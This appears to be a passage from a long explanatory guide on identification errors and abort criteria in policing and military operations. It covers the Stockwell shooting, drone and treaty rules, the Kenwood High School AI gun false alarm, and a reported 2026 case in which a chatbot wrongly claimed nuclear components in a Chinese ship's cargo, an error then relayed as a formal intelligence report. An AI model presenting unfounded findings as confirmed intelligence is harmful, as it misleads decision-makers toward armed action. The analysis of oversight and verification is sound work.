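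The written evidence of Laurence's doubt is in dispute. His entry in the surveillance log originally read that he believed the man was Osman, and somebody later inserted the word "not". Laurence suggested that he must have corrected a mistake at that evening's debriefing. One document examiner thought that a different person had added the word with a different pen. Another found no evidence of a different ink and thought the handwriting was closest to Laurence's.

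### The request for a percentage

Surveillance teams in kidnap cases often give a percentage for how certain they are of an identification. At about 09:59 Dick asked for one, and a superintendent asked for a mark out of ten.

James thought the question ridiculous. He replied that the man had looked like a good possible at 09:39 and that nobody had seen him closely since. He put the question to his team and got no answer. Dick and others near her said they were told that the team could not give a percentage but believed the man was Osman.

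The silence was the most informative reply she could have had, because it meant that nobody had seen him well enough to say. By the time it reached her, it sounded like a firm belief that people were reluctant to express as a number.

A rough calculation suggests how weak the evidence was. The shared door gave a one-in-nine chance that the man was a suspect. If surveillance officers would report a "good possible likeness" for four in five glimpses of the real suspect and one in five glimpses of another resident, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about one in three, and Laurence's opinion would lower it.

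The police had also not decided beforehand what they would do at 30% or at 80%, so even an accurate percentage would have left Dick with the same decision. She could more usefully have asked who had seen the man's full face and what each of them thought. She would have heard that one thought he was possibly the suspect, one thought he looked similar, one thought he was not the suspect, and two could not say.

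### What "stop" meant

As the bus neared Stockwell, Dick decided that the man must not get into the Underground. According to the log she wrote up hours later, the firearms officers were to arrest him before he could. The team's own adviser received the order over two telephone lines. C told him to intercept the man, and Dick's adviser told him to stop the man getting on the train. The team's adviser then radioed the cars, "they want us to stop the subject getting on the tube", which no longer mentioned an arrest.

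Dick, C and both advisers later said that "stop" was an ordinary police word meaning "stop and detain". The officers in the cars had reason to understand it differently. That morning they had learned that they might have to use "unusual tactics", that a suspect who ignored a challenge might have to be shot, and that they should trust the intelligence they received. C had agreed that the bombers were "deadly and determined". The team had drawn special ammunition. Its leader took the order to mean "detain him if possible", but thought that his officers might well have to shoot. Another officer concluded that the man must be stopped "immediately and at any cost".

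The IPCC faulted the briefings because nobody had told the firearms officers that Kratos was a last resort, for use only when they were sure who the person was. It also faulted Dick's order, which it thought should have said that Kratos was not in force. The European Court of Human Rights records that the Crown Prosecution Service, which decides on prosecutions in England and Wales, criticised C for not warning the team that some of the people they stopped would be harmless.

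De Menezes picked up a free newspaper, went through the ticket barrier with his travel card and boarded a waiting train. Ivor sat down near him. When the firearms officers reached the platform, out of radio range, Ivor shouted that the man was there. De Menezes stood up. Ivor grabbed him, pinned his arms and pushed him back into his seat, and two officers shot him in the head. They said they had honestly believed he was about to set off a bomb. Both described a bulky jacket, but station camera footage shows a thin denim one.

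The same team misidentified two more people in the next few moments. One officer forced Ivor to the floor and held a pistol to his head until Ivor said he was a police officer. Another aimed at a man on the tracks, who turned out to be the train driver hiding in the tunnel. Both men survived because the officers held their fire long enough to identify them.

### A prepared action for each answer

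The plan for Scotia Road covered only the case in which the firearms team was already outside when someone left. When investigators asked C what the plan had been if the team was not available, he said there was none, because the team was always going to be available. The IPCC also found that the risk assessments had not considered a mistaken or uncertain identification, or a suspect leaving early.

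A better plan has an action ready for each thing officers may find out. The table below sets out such a plan for Scotia Road, using resources the police had that morning or could have asked for. It is a reconstruction, not a police document.

| What officers find | Prepared action | People | Place | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is the suspect | Arrest him | Firearms team, with a surveillance officer who has seen his face | A quiet stretch of the route, out of sight of the flats | Before the bus stop, about five minutes' walk from the door |
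| He is not the suspect | Let him go, and tell every unit that nobody is to follow him | The surveillance leader, after hearing from everyone who saw his face | Wherever he is | At once |
| Nobody can tell | Stop him briefly, ask who he is and look at his papers | Two detectives, with firearms officers close by | The same quiet stretch | Before the bus stop |
| He moves before the team is ready | Make the same brief stop with whoever is there | Armed surveillance officers, named in advance | The first open place on his route | Before he boards a bus |
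| He enters a crowded place | Stop him at the entrance, and hold the bus or train if he gets past | The nearest armed officers, with one commander who tells them how sure the identification is | Outside the entrance | Before the ticket barrier, because the radios fail underground |

The target's route sets the deadlines, because he may board a bus before a briefing ends. Each action also needs people who are already within reach of the place. Planners can test the fourth row at any moment by asking who would stop him if he came out now. At Scotia Road, nobody had an answer to that question between 06:04 and 09:33.

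Armed surveillance officers are a poor choice for that row because they carried guns to protect themselves and the public, and had no training in arresting armed suspects. At the criminal trial in 2007, witnesses said the police would have used them as a last resort. They still belong in the table because the alternative was to let a possible bomber board a bus.

### The same morning with the table

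Under this plan the night-duty firearms team goes to Scotia Road and stays until the day team relieves it. The first resident comes out at about 07:36. Detectives stop each person round the corner, ask a few questions and let them go. By 09:30 they have done this six times, and may well know who lives in several of the flats.

At 09:33 the officer in the van said that someone else should have a look, which meant that nobody could tell whether de Menezes was the suspect. Under a containment plan, the detectives would have stopped him before he reached the bus stop. He was carrying a wallet with his name in it, and police later found under his body a letter addressed to him at 17 Scotia Road. Checking the wallet and letter would have taken a minute or two.

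If the firearms team is instead still two miles away, the man will be moving before it is ready, and two armed surveillance officers will have to stop him. If they miss him too, he will be on the bus, and someone will have to get on at a later stop and speak to him.

The police nearly questioned the man. A small team of detectives was trying to catch up with his bus, but at about 09:55 they stood down because he now seemed to be the suspect, and questioning him had become a job for the firearms team, which was still some distance behind. For the next several minutes nobody was in a position to question or arrest him. A plan with several possible actions therefore needs a rule that the people ready for one action stay in place until the people for the next have arrived.

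At 09:46 the note in the control room put Jean Charles de Menezes in the second row of the table. If everyone had acted on it, he would have gone to work. The surveillance officers never mentioned such an instruction in their evidence, so it may not have reached them. Minds seem to have changed a minute later because he got off a bus and ran back to it, which is some evidence about his behaviour but almost none about his identity. Moving him back into the first row should have required a better look at him.

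At 09:59 de Menezes was in the third row again because the percentage was missing. Four minutes later he reached the station entrance. Ivor offered, through James, to have the armed surveillance officers already beside him make the stop, and Dick agreed. Then C told her that the firearms team had arrived, and she gave them the job. The first firearms officer passed the ticket barrier about a minute and a half after de Menezes. At the trial the team's leader said that an earlier order to get ready would have let them intercept him between the bus and the station.

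The police could reasonably object that this criticism relies on hindsight. Stopping residents near the flats might have warned a bomber inside, who might then have escaped or blown up the building. Officers could have died challenging the real Osman on the pavement. These risks were real, but McDowall had already accepted them in his strategy, and they were smaller on a quiet street than on a bus. The commanders also had two addresses to watch that morning, after two exhausting weeks, but this does not explain why a firearms team was waiting at Scotland Yard.

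A more worrying objection is that an early stop might also have gone wrong. The officers making it would have heard the same briefing, and they could have killed a frightened man outside his home when he reached into his pocket for his wallet. The table helps only if the briefing also covers the other rows and tells the officers that most of the people they stop will be neighbours. A safe stop then seems much more likely. The Crown Prosecution Service concluded that events would have unfolded differently if the firearms team had arrived in time to support the surveillance officers.

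The delay would have been just as bad if de Menezes had been a bomber, because he would have boarded a bus twice and then a train with armed officers behind him all the way. When police act more readily on a likeness, they miss fewer attackers but raise more false alarms. Having people outside the flats at seven o'clock would have reduced the risk of both errors.

### Three legal answers

In July 2006 the Crown Prosecution Service decided that no individual officer should face trial. To convict the two officers who fired, prosecutors would have had to prove that the officers did not honestly believe they were facing a lethal threat, and all the available evidence suggested that they did believe this. Others had made mistakes, but there was too little evidence that any mistake was serious enough to be a crime.

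The Crown Prosecution Service prosecuted the Office of the Commissioner, as an employer, rather than individual officers. It brought the case under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from the risks their work creates, as far as is reasonably practicable. On 1 November 2007 the jury convicted the Office, and the court fined it. The jurors added that they did not hold Dick personally culpable. The judge agreed, called her situation extremely difficult, and praised Ivor for seizing a man he believed was a suicide bomber.

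At the inquest in December 2008 the jury returned an open verdict, which left unsettled whether the killing was lawful.

De Menezes's cousin, Patricia Armani Da Silva, complained to the European Court of Human Rights in January 2008 about the decision not to prosecute any individual. In March 2016 the Court held by 13 votes to four that Britain had not breached its duty to investigate the death (European Sources Online, 2016). The judges in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* also said that an officer's "good reasons" for believing force necessary should be judged subjectively, from that officer's point of view. They did not decide whether the operation had been properly planned, the point on which Britain had lost in *McCann*.

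This relies heavily on the people whose information forms the belief, yet those who pass on a false identification may each have made an error too small to be a crime. The only conviction in the case was for how the organisation ran the operation.

### What changed

The IPCC's *Stockwell 1* (2007) lists sixteen recommendations, most of them for the police inspectorate to take forward. Several deal directly with the failures of that morning. The inspectorate was to review:

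- the division of responsibility between commanders, especially when a designated senior officer is present;
- risk assessments, which should learn from the failure to consider a mistaken identity;
- the arrangements for having firearms officers in place when a surveillance team may need to stop someone;
- the language of command, so that terms such as "stop" have one clear meaning;
- the means by which doubts about a target's identity reach commanders quickly.

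The IPCC also wanted police to record their briefings and decisions, and asked the Metropolitan Police to improve communications inside the Underground. If control room staff had learned of the uncertainty at the last moment, they could not have told the officers on the platform.

The Metropolitan Police dropped the name Kratos in early 2008. It replaced the code words for authorising a fatal shot with a plain English phrase, and the designated senior officer with an "extreme threat tactical commander". This officer monitors an operation and takes over tactical command only when a threat of suicide bombing becomes apparent, which removes some of the confusion over who is silver commander.

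The College of Policing's *Command* (2013, last updated August 2025) contains the current national rules. Under these rules, gold, silver and bronze are the strategic, tactical and operational firearms commanders, and the roles depend on function, not rank. Nobody investigating the crime may act as strategic or tactical commander, except possibly in kidnaps. For a planned operation, the strategic commander must approve the tactical plan and its contingencies before armed officers deploy.

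Even after a plan is approved, a commander must separately authorise officers to carry it out, and should then confirm to the armed officers which tactics they may use. At Stockwell this would have meant telling the team, before it left its cars, that it was there to make an arrest. The College of Policing also wants police to make audio recordings of planning meetings where practicable. According to the UK Government's *Code of Practice on Armed Policing*, firearms should always be a last resort.

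These rules would have exposed the main weakness at Scotia Road if someone approving the plan had asked about its contingencies. But the College of Policing does not list the contingencies a plan must cover, so a commander could still approve one that doesn't say what to do if nobody can tell whether a person is the suspect. The *Command* guidance also has no specific rule for passing on a surveillance officer's disagreement about identity. The College's separate guidance on armed deployment makes everyone who handles intelligence responsible for keeping it full, current and accurate, and requires the tactical commander to have it probed or clarified as far as time allows. Dick could fairly say that she had probed it, although she asked one person, who answered for several.

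## Writing abort criteria

The contingency table for Scotia Road assumes that officers learn who a man is before they act. Often they learn it later, when a team is already walking towards the car or an aircraft is already in the air. By then it is easier to carry on, because people have committed themselves, the radio is busy, and anyone with a doubt has to interrupt a superior to voice it. An *abort criterion* is a condition, fixed in advance, on which people call off an intervention already under way. With a written criterion, anyone with a doubt only has to report that the condition has been met, because everyone has already agreed to stop when it is.

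A good abort criterion includes a fallback, because aborting need not mean letting the target go. Officers who call off an arrest can still hold the car behind the barrier or watch it.

### The parts of a criterion

Suppose the inspector at the ferry port sends two officers to arrest the man in the blue hatchback and tells them to abort "if there is serious doubt about who he is". That leaves open how much doubt is serious, who has to have it, when it is too late, and what to do if nobody has an opinion. A usable version might read:

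> The officer on the left reads the number plate aloud as you approach. If any character differs from the record, go back to the barrier. If you reach the rear bumper before she has read the whole plate, do the same.

The trigger is something one officer can see and the other can hear. "Serious doubt" works poorly as a trigger because it is a state of mind, and two people can still be arguing about it when the ferry leaves.

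The criterion also names the person who checks whether it has been met. Otherwise, each officer can assume that the other is checking. Weapons programmes do not always settle who will do this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the U.S. government for Congress. Of the ten officials surveyed, all building military AI projects, some of which identify targets, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may be decided later.

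The deadline has to fall before the *point of no return*, the last moment anyone can call off the intervention. Suppose the officers will pull the car door open 30 seconds after setting off and cannot safely back away after that. An operator in the control room who spots an error needs perhaps five seconds to be sure of it and five to report it by radio, and the officers need another five to react. Her deadline is therefore 15 seconds after they set off. The officer reading the plate can speak directly to her colleague, so her deadline is about 25 seconds after they set off.

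The last part is the default, which is what happens if no answer comes. In the example, silence means abort.

### What silence should mean

Without a default, an unanswered question leaves the decision to whoever is under the most pressure. The right default depends on whether silence is evidence about the target. If the force that entered the robber's record answers 19 out of 20 calls in time, regardless of who the driver is, an unanswered call is no evidence about him. An inspector who was 30% sure before the call is still 30% sure and should do whatever was right at 30%. The default should therefore be to continue when the existing evidence already justifies the response, and to abort when the plan relied on the answer to justify it.

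New evidence against the identification is the clearest case for "continue". Officers can't wait for every possible objection before making an arrest, but an objection that does come should carry a lot of weight. Suppose the inspector is 90% sure the driver is the robber, and an officer who has seen the driver's whole face would correctly say "not him" of eight in ten strangers and mistakenly say it of one in ten real robbers. Her "not him" cuts the probability from 90% to 53%, below the 63% at which the earlier table of losses favoured an arrest. One credible objection should be enough to send the officers back to the barrier.

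The argument against treating silence as "continue" is that it may only mean nobody looked. On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), the likely cause was outdated data. American forces struck 1,000 targets that day with the help of Maven, a command system made by Palantir, which has since changed the software to re-review its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. An abort criterion can require the same review by giving evidence an expiry date, so that silence means "continue" only if someone has rechecked the target within, say, the last day.

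When a target drops out of view, whatever reappears may not be the same target. A blue hatchback that passes behind a lorry for three seconds is surely the same car, but one that goes unseen through a busy junction may not be. The trigger for aborting can be a set number of seconds out of sight, or losing sight of the target in a place with more than one exit. If nobody reports seeing the target, officers should abort any use of force until someone has identified it again. A gunman who slips round a corner towards a school is still just as dangerous, so officers should keep searching for him and act at once on what he does when they find him, but they should not tackle a man just because he is wearing a similar coat.

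Confirmation can fail because the records desk says "no" or because it doesn't answer. A "no" should always trigger an abort. If there is no answer, the barrier should stay down, but officers should not make an arrest that rests on the record. The American rule that a database hit alone is not probable cause also blocks such an arrest. An unstaffed desk helps an armed robber less than it may seem, because he is still behind the barrier, and if he pulls out a gun, officers can act on that without hearing from the desk.

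If the response is force, silence about bystanders should nearly always mean "abort", because a commander also hears no reports of bystanders when nobody has checked for them. The officer in front should have to say "clear" before anyone uses force. The exception is a target who is about to kill the bystanders. Their presence is then the reason to act, and an abort criterion based only on the number of people present would protect the attacker. The wording has to compare the danger of acting with the danger of waiting.

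People disagree most about whether lost communications should trigger an abort, because an enemy can cause the loss. Just Security describes how earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that explodes on its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could fly on to Russian airfields if the radio signal dropped. If a lost signal always meant "abort", an enemy could defeat every such drone by jamming it, even though a person had already chosen the target. But nobody can tell a drone out of contact that an ambulance has just pulled up. It seems reasonable to let the drone continue against the chosen target for a short fixed time, perhaps seconds for a moving vehicle and longer for a parked bomber. Similarly, a police officer whose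 radio dies halfway through an arrest should usually finish it, since backing away from a man who now knows he is wanted is more dangerous.

Approval for a stop should also expire if the stop has not begun by an agreed time, because the evidence behind the approval goes stale. A timer with an alarm can check this reliably. For containment, the argument for automatic expiry partly reverses. If containment lifts automatically after half an hour, an attacker only has to wait, but if it lasts until someone remembers to lift it, a legitimate user may be locked out overnight.

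A third possible default is to refer the question to someone more senior. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, signed a memorandum in September 2026 that does this for counter-drone equipment. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that if an official has not ruled on a request for equipment within 30 days, the person who asked notifies the secretary's office. The rule covers approval to field the equipment and leaves the rules for using it against a drone unchanged. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and requires a signed explanation for each refusal. This makes it easier to approve a request than to refuse it. A port could use escalation with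 the burden reversed, so that when the half-hour expires, a more senior officer must give a reason for keeping the barrier down.

### Two written rules

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the best-known abort criterion in law. Under Article 57(2)(b), forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

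The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to break it off or get input from its operator. Testing and training must provide enough confidence that the weapon will do so.

| | Article 57(2)(b) | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It becomes apparent that the target is not military, has special protection, or would cost too many civilian lives | The weapon cannot finish within its intended limits |
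| Who checks | Nobody in particular | The weapon |
| Deadline | None stated | Before the weapon continues |
| If nobody answers | The attack goes on | The engagement ends |

The gaps in the treaty rule are partly deliberate. The preceding paragraph applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but this one does not specify who must act, so it can also cover a pilot or gunner who sees something the planners did not. The rule is weak because it depends on what "becomes apparent", and someone who is not looking will notice little. Other parts of the Protocol address some of this weakness. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, and if there is doubt about whether a school or a house is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it is not.

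The directive's clause has a stricter default, but its trigger has little to do with identity. A drone that reaches the right area at the right time and finds a school bus there is still within its limits of time and place. Other parts of the directive address that danger by requiring operators to follow the law of war and requiring that people be able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. Under the 2012 edition, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications also could not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen.

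The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive by 3 September, with yearly reviews to follow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Public reporting showed no new edition by early December 2026, so the revision is either overdue or unpublished, and the 2023 text is the one to work from.

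Other documents suggest how the default on silence may change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop, and silence would mean "continue" instead of "abort". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and the new wording describes the future. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, though that phrase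 would not settle what silence means.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and U.S. Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

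An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, it combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified components for a nuclear weapons programme among the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

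The second use may have done as much damage as the first. A colleague who saw a chatbot's answer on a screen might have asked to see the manifest. But according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the commanders received a report formatted like any other, and they treated it as accurate. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see the source.

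According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four of CNN's sources described the move to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation before anyone acted on the water, and the ship sailed on. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN never learned what the ship was actually carrying.

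The public evidence does not settle whether someone caught the error by applying a written criterion or just happened to be curious, and the difference matters a great deal. The accounts mention only unnamed "officials" and cite no rule. Keating notes that nobody outside knows how the error came to light, and TechRadar's *It almost started a war* found no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. Boarding a foreign ship may well need approval from someone senior who routinely asks for the evidence, in which case a procedure worked, though late. However, officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how the military verifies what AI tools produce, and a rule about sources would more naturally apply before the aircraft took off. Curiosity, or a senior officer's habit of asking, seems slightly more likely than a written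 criterion. Either way, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before.

A short abort criterion for this operation could have required a second analyst to read the manifest and the intercepts, without the chatbot's summary, and report whether they showed nuclear components. If that analyst had not answered by the time the aircraft were due to leave, the aircraft would have stayed on the ground and the navy would have followed the ship. A cargo ship is slow and hard to hide, so little is lost by following it unless it is about to reach port. The ship's destination would have determined how long the Americans could wait, but the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify it.

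### Aborting too readily

Each added abort criterion makes it more likely that a justified intervention will be called off. If a plan has six criteria, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly triggering, about 26% of justified interventions will be called off. Officers who see a quarter of their good arrests called off will probably start ignoring the criteria.

The harm from false aborts depends mostly on the fallback. In the earlier table, the loss was 5 for arresting a real robber, 15 for containing him and 100 for letting him go. With a 26% rate of false aborts, falling back on containment adds an average loss of about 2.6 for each real robber, and letting him go adds about 25. A team with a good cordon can therefore use sensitive triggers. A crew facing a missile has no fallback, so it has to choose a few triggers and make each one reliable.

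A target who learns the triggers can also try to set them off, by staying near bystanders if officers hold back there, or by interfering with the signal if losing it ends the engagement. Planners can keep the exact thresholds secret and avoid relying on one trigger that the target controls. The target also has less to gain from setting off a trigger if the fallback still contains them. Dropping the bystander trigger altogether would be wrong, and in war it would be illegal for states bound by Additional Protocol I. The Protocol forbids using civilians as shields, but one side's breach does not release the other from its duty to take precautions.

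### An abort card for a vehicle

Suppose the blue hatchback drives out of the port at 18:00, just before the barrier comes down. An officer at the exit gets a clear look at the driver and thinks he matches the photograph, which raises the inspector's estimate that he is the man in it from 30% to 70%. Three unmarked police cars catch up with him on a road where he will reach a town at about 18:20. The inspector plans to box him in on an empty straight, with one car in front, one beside him and one behind, all slowing together.

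The lead car will brake at 18:14:00, and no one can abort after that, because a half-finished box would leave a warned and possibly armed driver among moving cars. If anyone aborts before then, the three cars drop back and follow him, while other officers hold traffic at temporary lights well short of the town so they can take a closer look at him there. The times below are illustrative, and a real force would set them by practising.

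| What aborts the box | Who checks | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer who has seen the driver's face reports that he is not the wanted man | A control-room operator, who asks each of them by name | 18:12:00 | Continue |
| The force that entered the record does not confirm that the warrant is valid | A second operator, on the telephone since 18:01 | 18:11:00 | Abort |
| No police car has seen the hatchback for ten seconds | The passenger in the rear car, who keeps calling "in sight" | 18:13:40 | Abort, and read the whole plate again |
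| A car misses the radio check at 18:13:00 | The drivers, who listen for one another | 18:13:40 | Abort |
| Anyone else is within 100 metres of where the box will close | The driver of the lead car, who must say "clear" | 18:13:55 | Abort |
| The lead car has not braked by the end of the straight | A control-room clock with an alarm | 18:15:00 | Abort |

A radio call takes about 20 seconds to reach all three drivers and take effect, so the checks that depend on a radio call end by 18:13:40. The lead driver can look for bystanders until five seconds before braking, because he doesn't need a message from anyone to decide not to brake.

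The second row is strict because its 70% covers only who the driver is. If 15% of such entries are out of date, the chance that he is the right man and still wanted is about 60%, just below the 63% needed to justify an arrest.

Suppose the force answers at 18:11:30, half a minute late, and the warrant is valid. The cars have already dropped back and need about two minutes to get into position again. That would be 18:13:30, after the time set for the radio check and with ten seconds left for the remaining radio calls. The commander could restart the box only by skipping part of the card, so the cars keep following. The officers at the temporary lights now know the warrant is valid and only have to find out whether the driver is the man it names.

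## Who gives the order, and how a cancellation reaches those who act

Suppose that at 18:11, three minutes before police cars are due to box in the blue hatchback, an officer who has seen the driver's face tells the control room that the driver is not the man they are looking for. The card calls for an abort. Someone still has to issue the order, and the three police drivers have to receive it, understand it as the sender meant it, and obey it.

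Any of these steps can fail. The operator who hears the objection may think only the inspector can call off the arrest, and lose a minute looking for him. Another radio call may drown out the message. "Leave him" could mean "don't box him in" or "stop following him". The lead driver may be so sure he has the right man that he brakes anyway. If each of the four steps works 95% of the time, independently, the override works about 81% of the time.

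Disobedience is sometimes right, because the lead driver may see a gun that the control room can't.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting for a lift with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert software searches images from the school system's security cameras for guns and sends an alert when it finds something that looks like one.

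Two sets of people review these alerts. According to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023), Omnilert's customers can check the images themselves or have the company do it, and Baltimore County chose the company. The school system's own safety staff then validate or cancel whatever Omnilert forwards. That evening Omnilert's reviewers forwarded the image of Allen.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed. The alert went out at 7:04 pm. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the school system's director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a county police officer who works with schools reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because school hours were over, the officer called the local precinct. The first officer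 arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

At least six police cars came, according to the students' legal complaint, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* describes. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no gun.

Human reviewers had quickly and correctly cancelled the alert, but the cancellation went by text message to the people who had received the alert, and the principal missed it. She had opened the alert in a text, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the complaint, she then sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. Cancelling the alert had no effect on the screenshot, which was now reaching people who had no particular reason to know about the cancellation.

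Officers were also now looking for a person with a weapon, without the doubt attached to the original alert, in which software had flagged an object in a student's hand.

### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported in November 2025. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, gives the fullest account of the office's findings. Fifteen people had received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The investigators thought someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could easily miss the cancellation text. The principal told them she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds.

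Officials said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. Investigators could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. They found that the school system had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

The inspector general found no bias in the software, which responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand and does not take race into account. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. He has also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which can't be determined from a finding about the software.

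The school system had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, puts the number of false alarms in the county at 12 a day. Spread evenly over about 180 campuses, that is one per school every 15 days, so a principal might see an alert that requires a police call about once every four years. This makes the principal's reaction more understandable, because someone who rarely handles a real alert would struggle to remember which office decides when shown a picture of what looks like a student with a gun.

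WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore television station, also reports a finding that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The inspector general recommended that the safety office review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that school executives and police train on the procedure twice a year.

### The lawsuit and the defence

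The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. Their claims include negligence, false arrest and unlawful search. No court has ruled on any of them. In the complaint, they accuse school officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). They want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group that represents them.

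The students also say that the responding officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general concluded that she hadn't seen it. A clearer message would have helped if she missed the cancellation, but if she read it and disagreed, the question is whether she had the authority to reverse it.

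The school system and the police declined to comment on the suit. The school system had said earlier that the inspector general's report affirmed its account and that its several layers of safety measures protect students. It accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all its administrators and police partners in November 2025. Myriam Rogers, then the superintendent, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

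That fairly describes the first two minutes. But Rogers also said that police go to a school only after a person has verified a credible threat, and on 20 October they went after three people had found no credible threat. The process she described relied on everyone with a copy of the alert waiting for the reviewers, but nothing in it made them wait.

### Rules for a cancellation

At any moment, one named person should have the authority to cancel, with a named deputy who takes over if that person doesn't answer. Everyone else who receives alerts should know who it is. Baltimore County had a version of this rule, since it expected administrators to work directly with the central safety office, but a rule people last heard in a meeting two years ago is little help during an evening alert. The alert itself should therefore include the person's name and telephone number. The principal did try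 to reach the safety staff at some point that evening, so someone also has to be available to answer the phone.

The alert and its cancellation should travel through the same channel, and the cancellation should replace the alert. Text messages can't do this, because the cancellation arrives as a second message and leaves the first unchanged. In an app, the page showing the picture can change to read "cancelled at 7:06", with the name of whoever cancelled it. This is the best reason for the inspector general's advice to use the app. If the channel breaks, everyone loses it at once, so the telephone should remain as a backup.

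Replacing an alert won't change screenshots already taken of it. The alert image could include an alert number and the words "check status before acting", which would at least remain when the image is copied.

Recipients should acknowledge a cancellation so that the sender knows who hasn't seen it. According to the complaint, the principal never acknowledged hers. Someone watching for replies could have phoned her at 7:08 and told her about the cancellation, nine minutes before she contacted the resource officer. Acknowledgement matters much more once officers are on their way. The dispatcher should call each crew by name and treat silence as "not received".

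Finally, the dispatcher should check the alert's status before sending anyone. This rule seems the most valuable because a false alert can bring armed officers only through the dispatcher, and the check works even if everyone earlier in the process has missed the cancellation. According to the complaint, the dispatch came at 7:21, fifteen minutes after the cancellation. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that cancellations go automatically into the dispatch system, that dispatchers verify the status of an alert, and that they tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. It also wants the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

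That last recommendation needs an exception, because nobody should have to find a reviewer before reporting a gun they can see. If the principal calls the police, the dispatcher can tell her that the safety office cancelled the alert at 7:06 and ask whether she has seen anything else. The cancellation stands if she has only the same picture, but if she has looked out of the window and seen a pistol, that is new evidence and the police should go. Omnilert's statement on the lawsuit included the principle that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is right for the alert, but it would be dangerous if it kept police from responding to new evidence of a threat.

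### Wording the order

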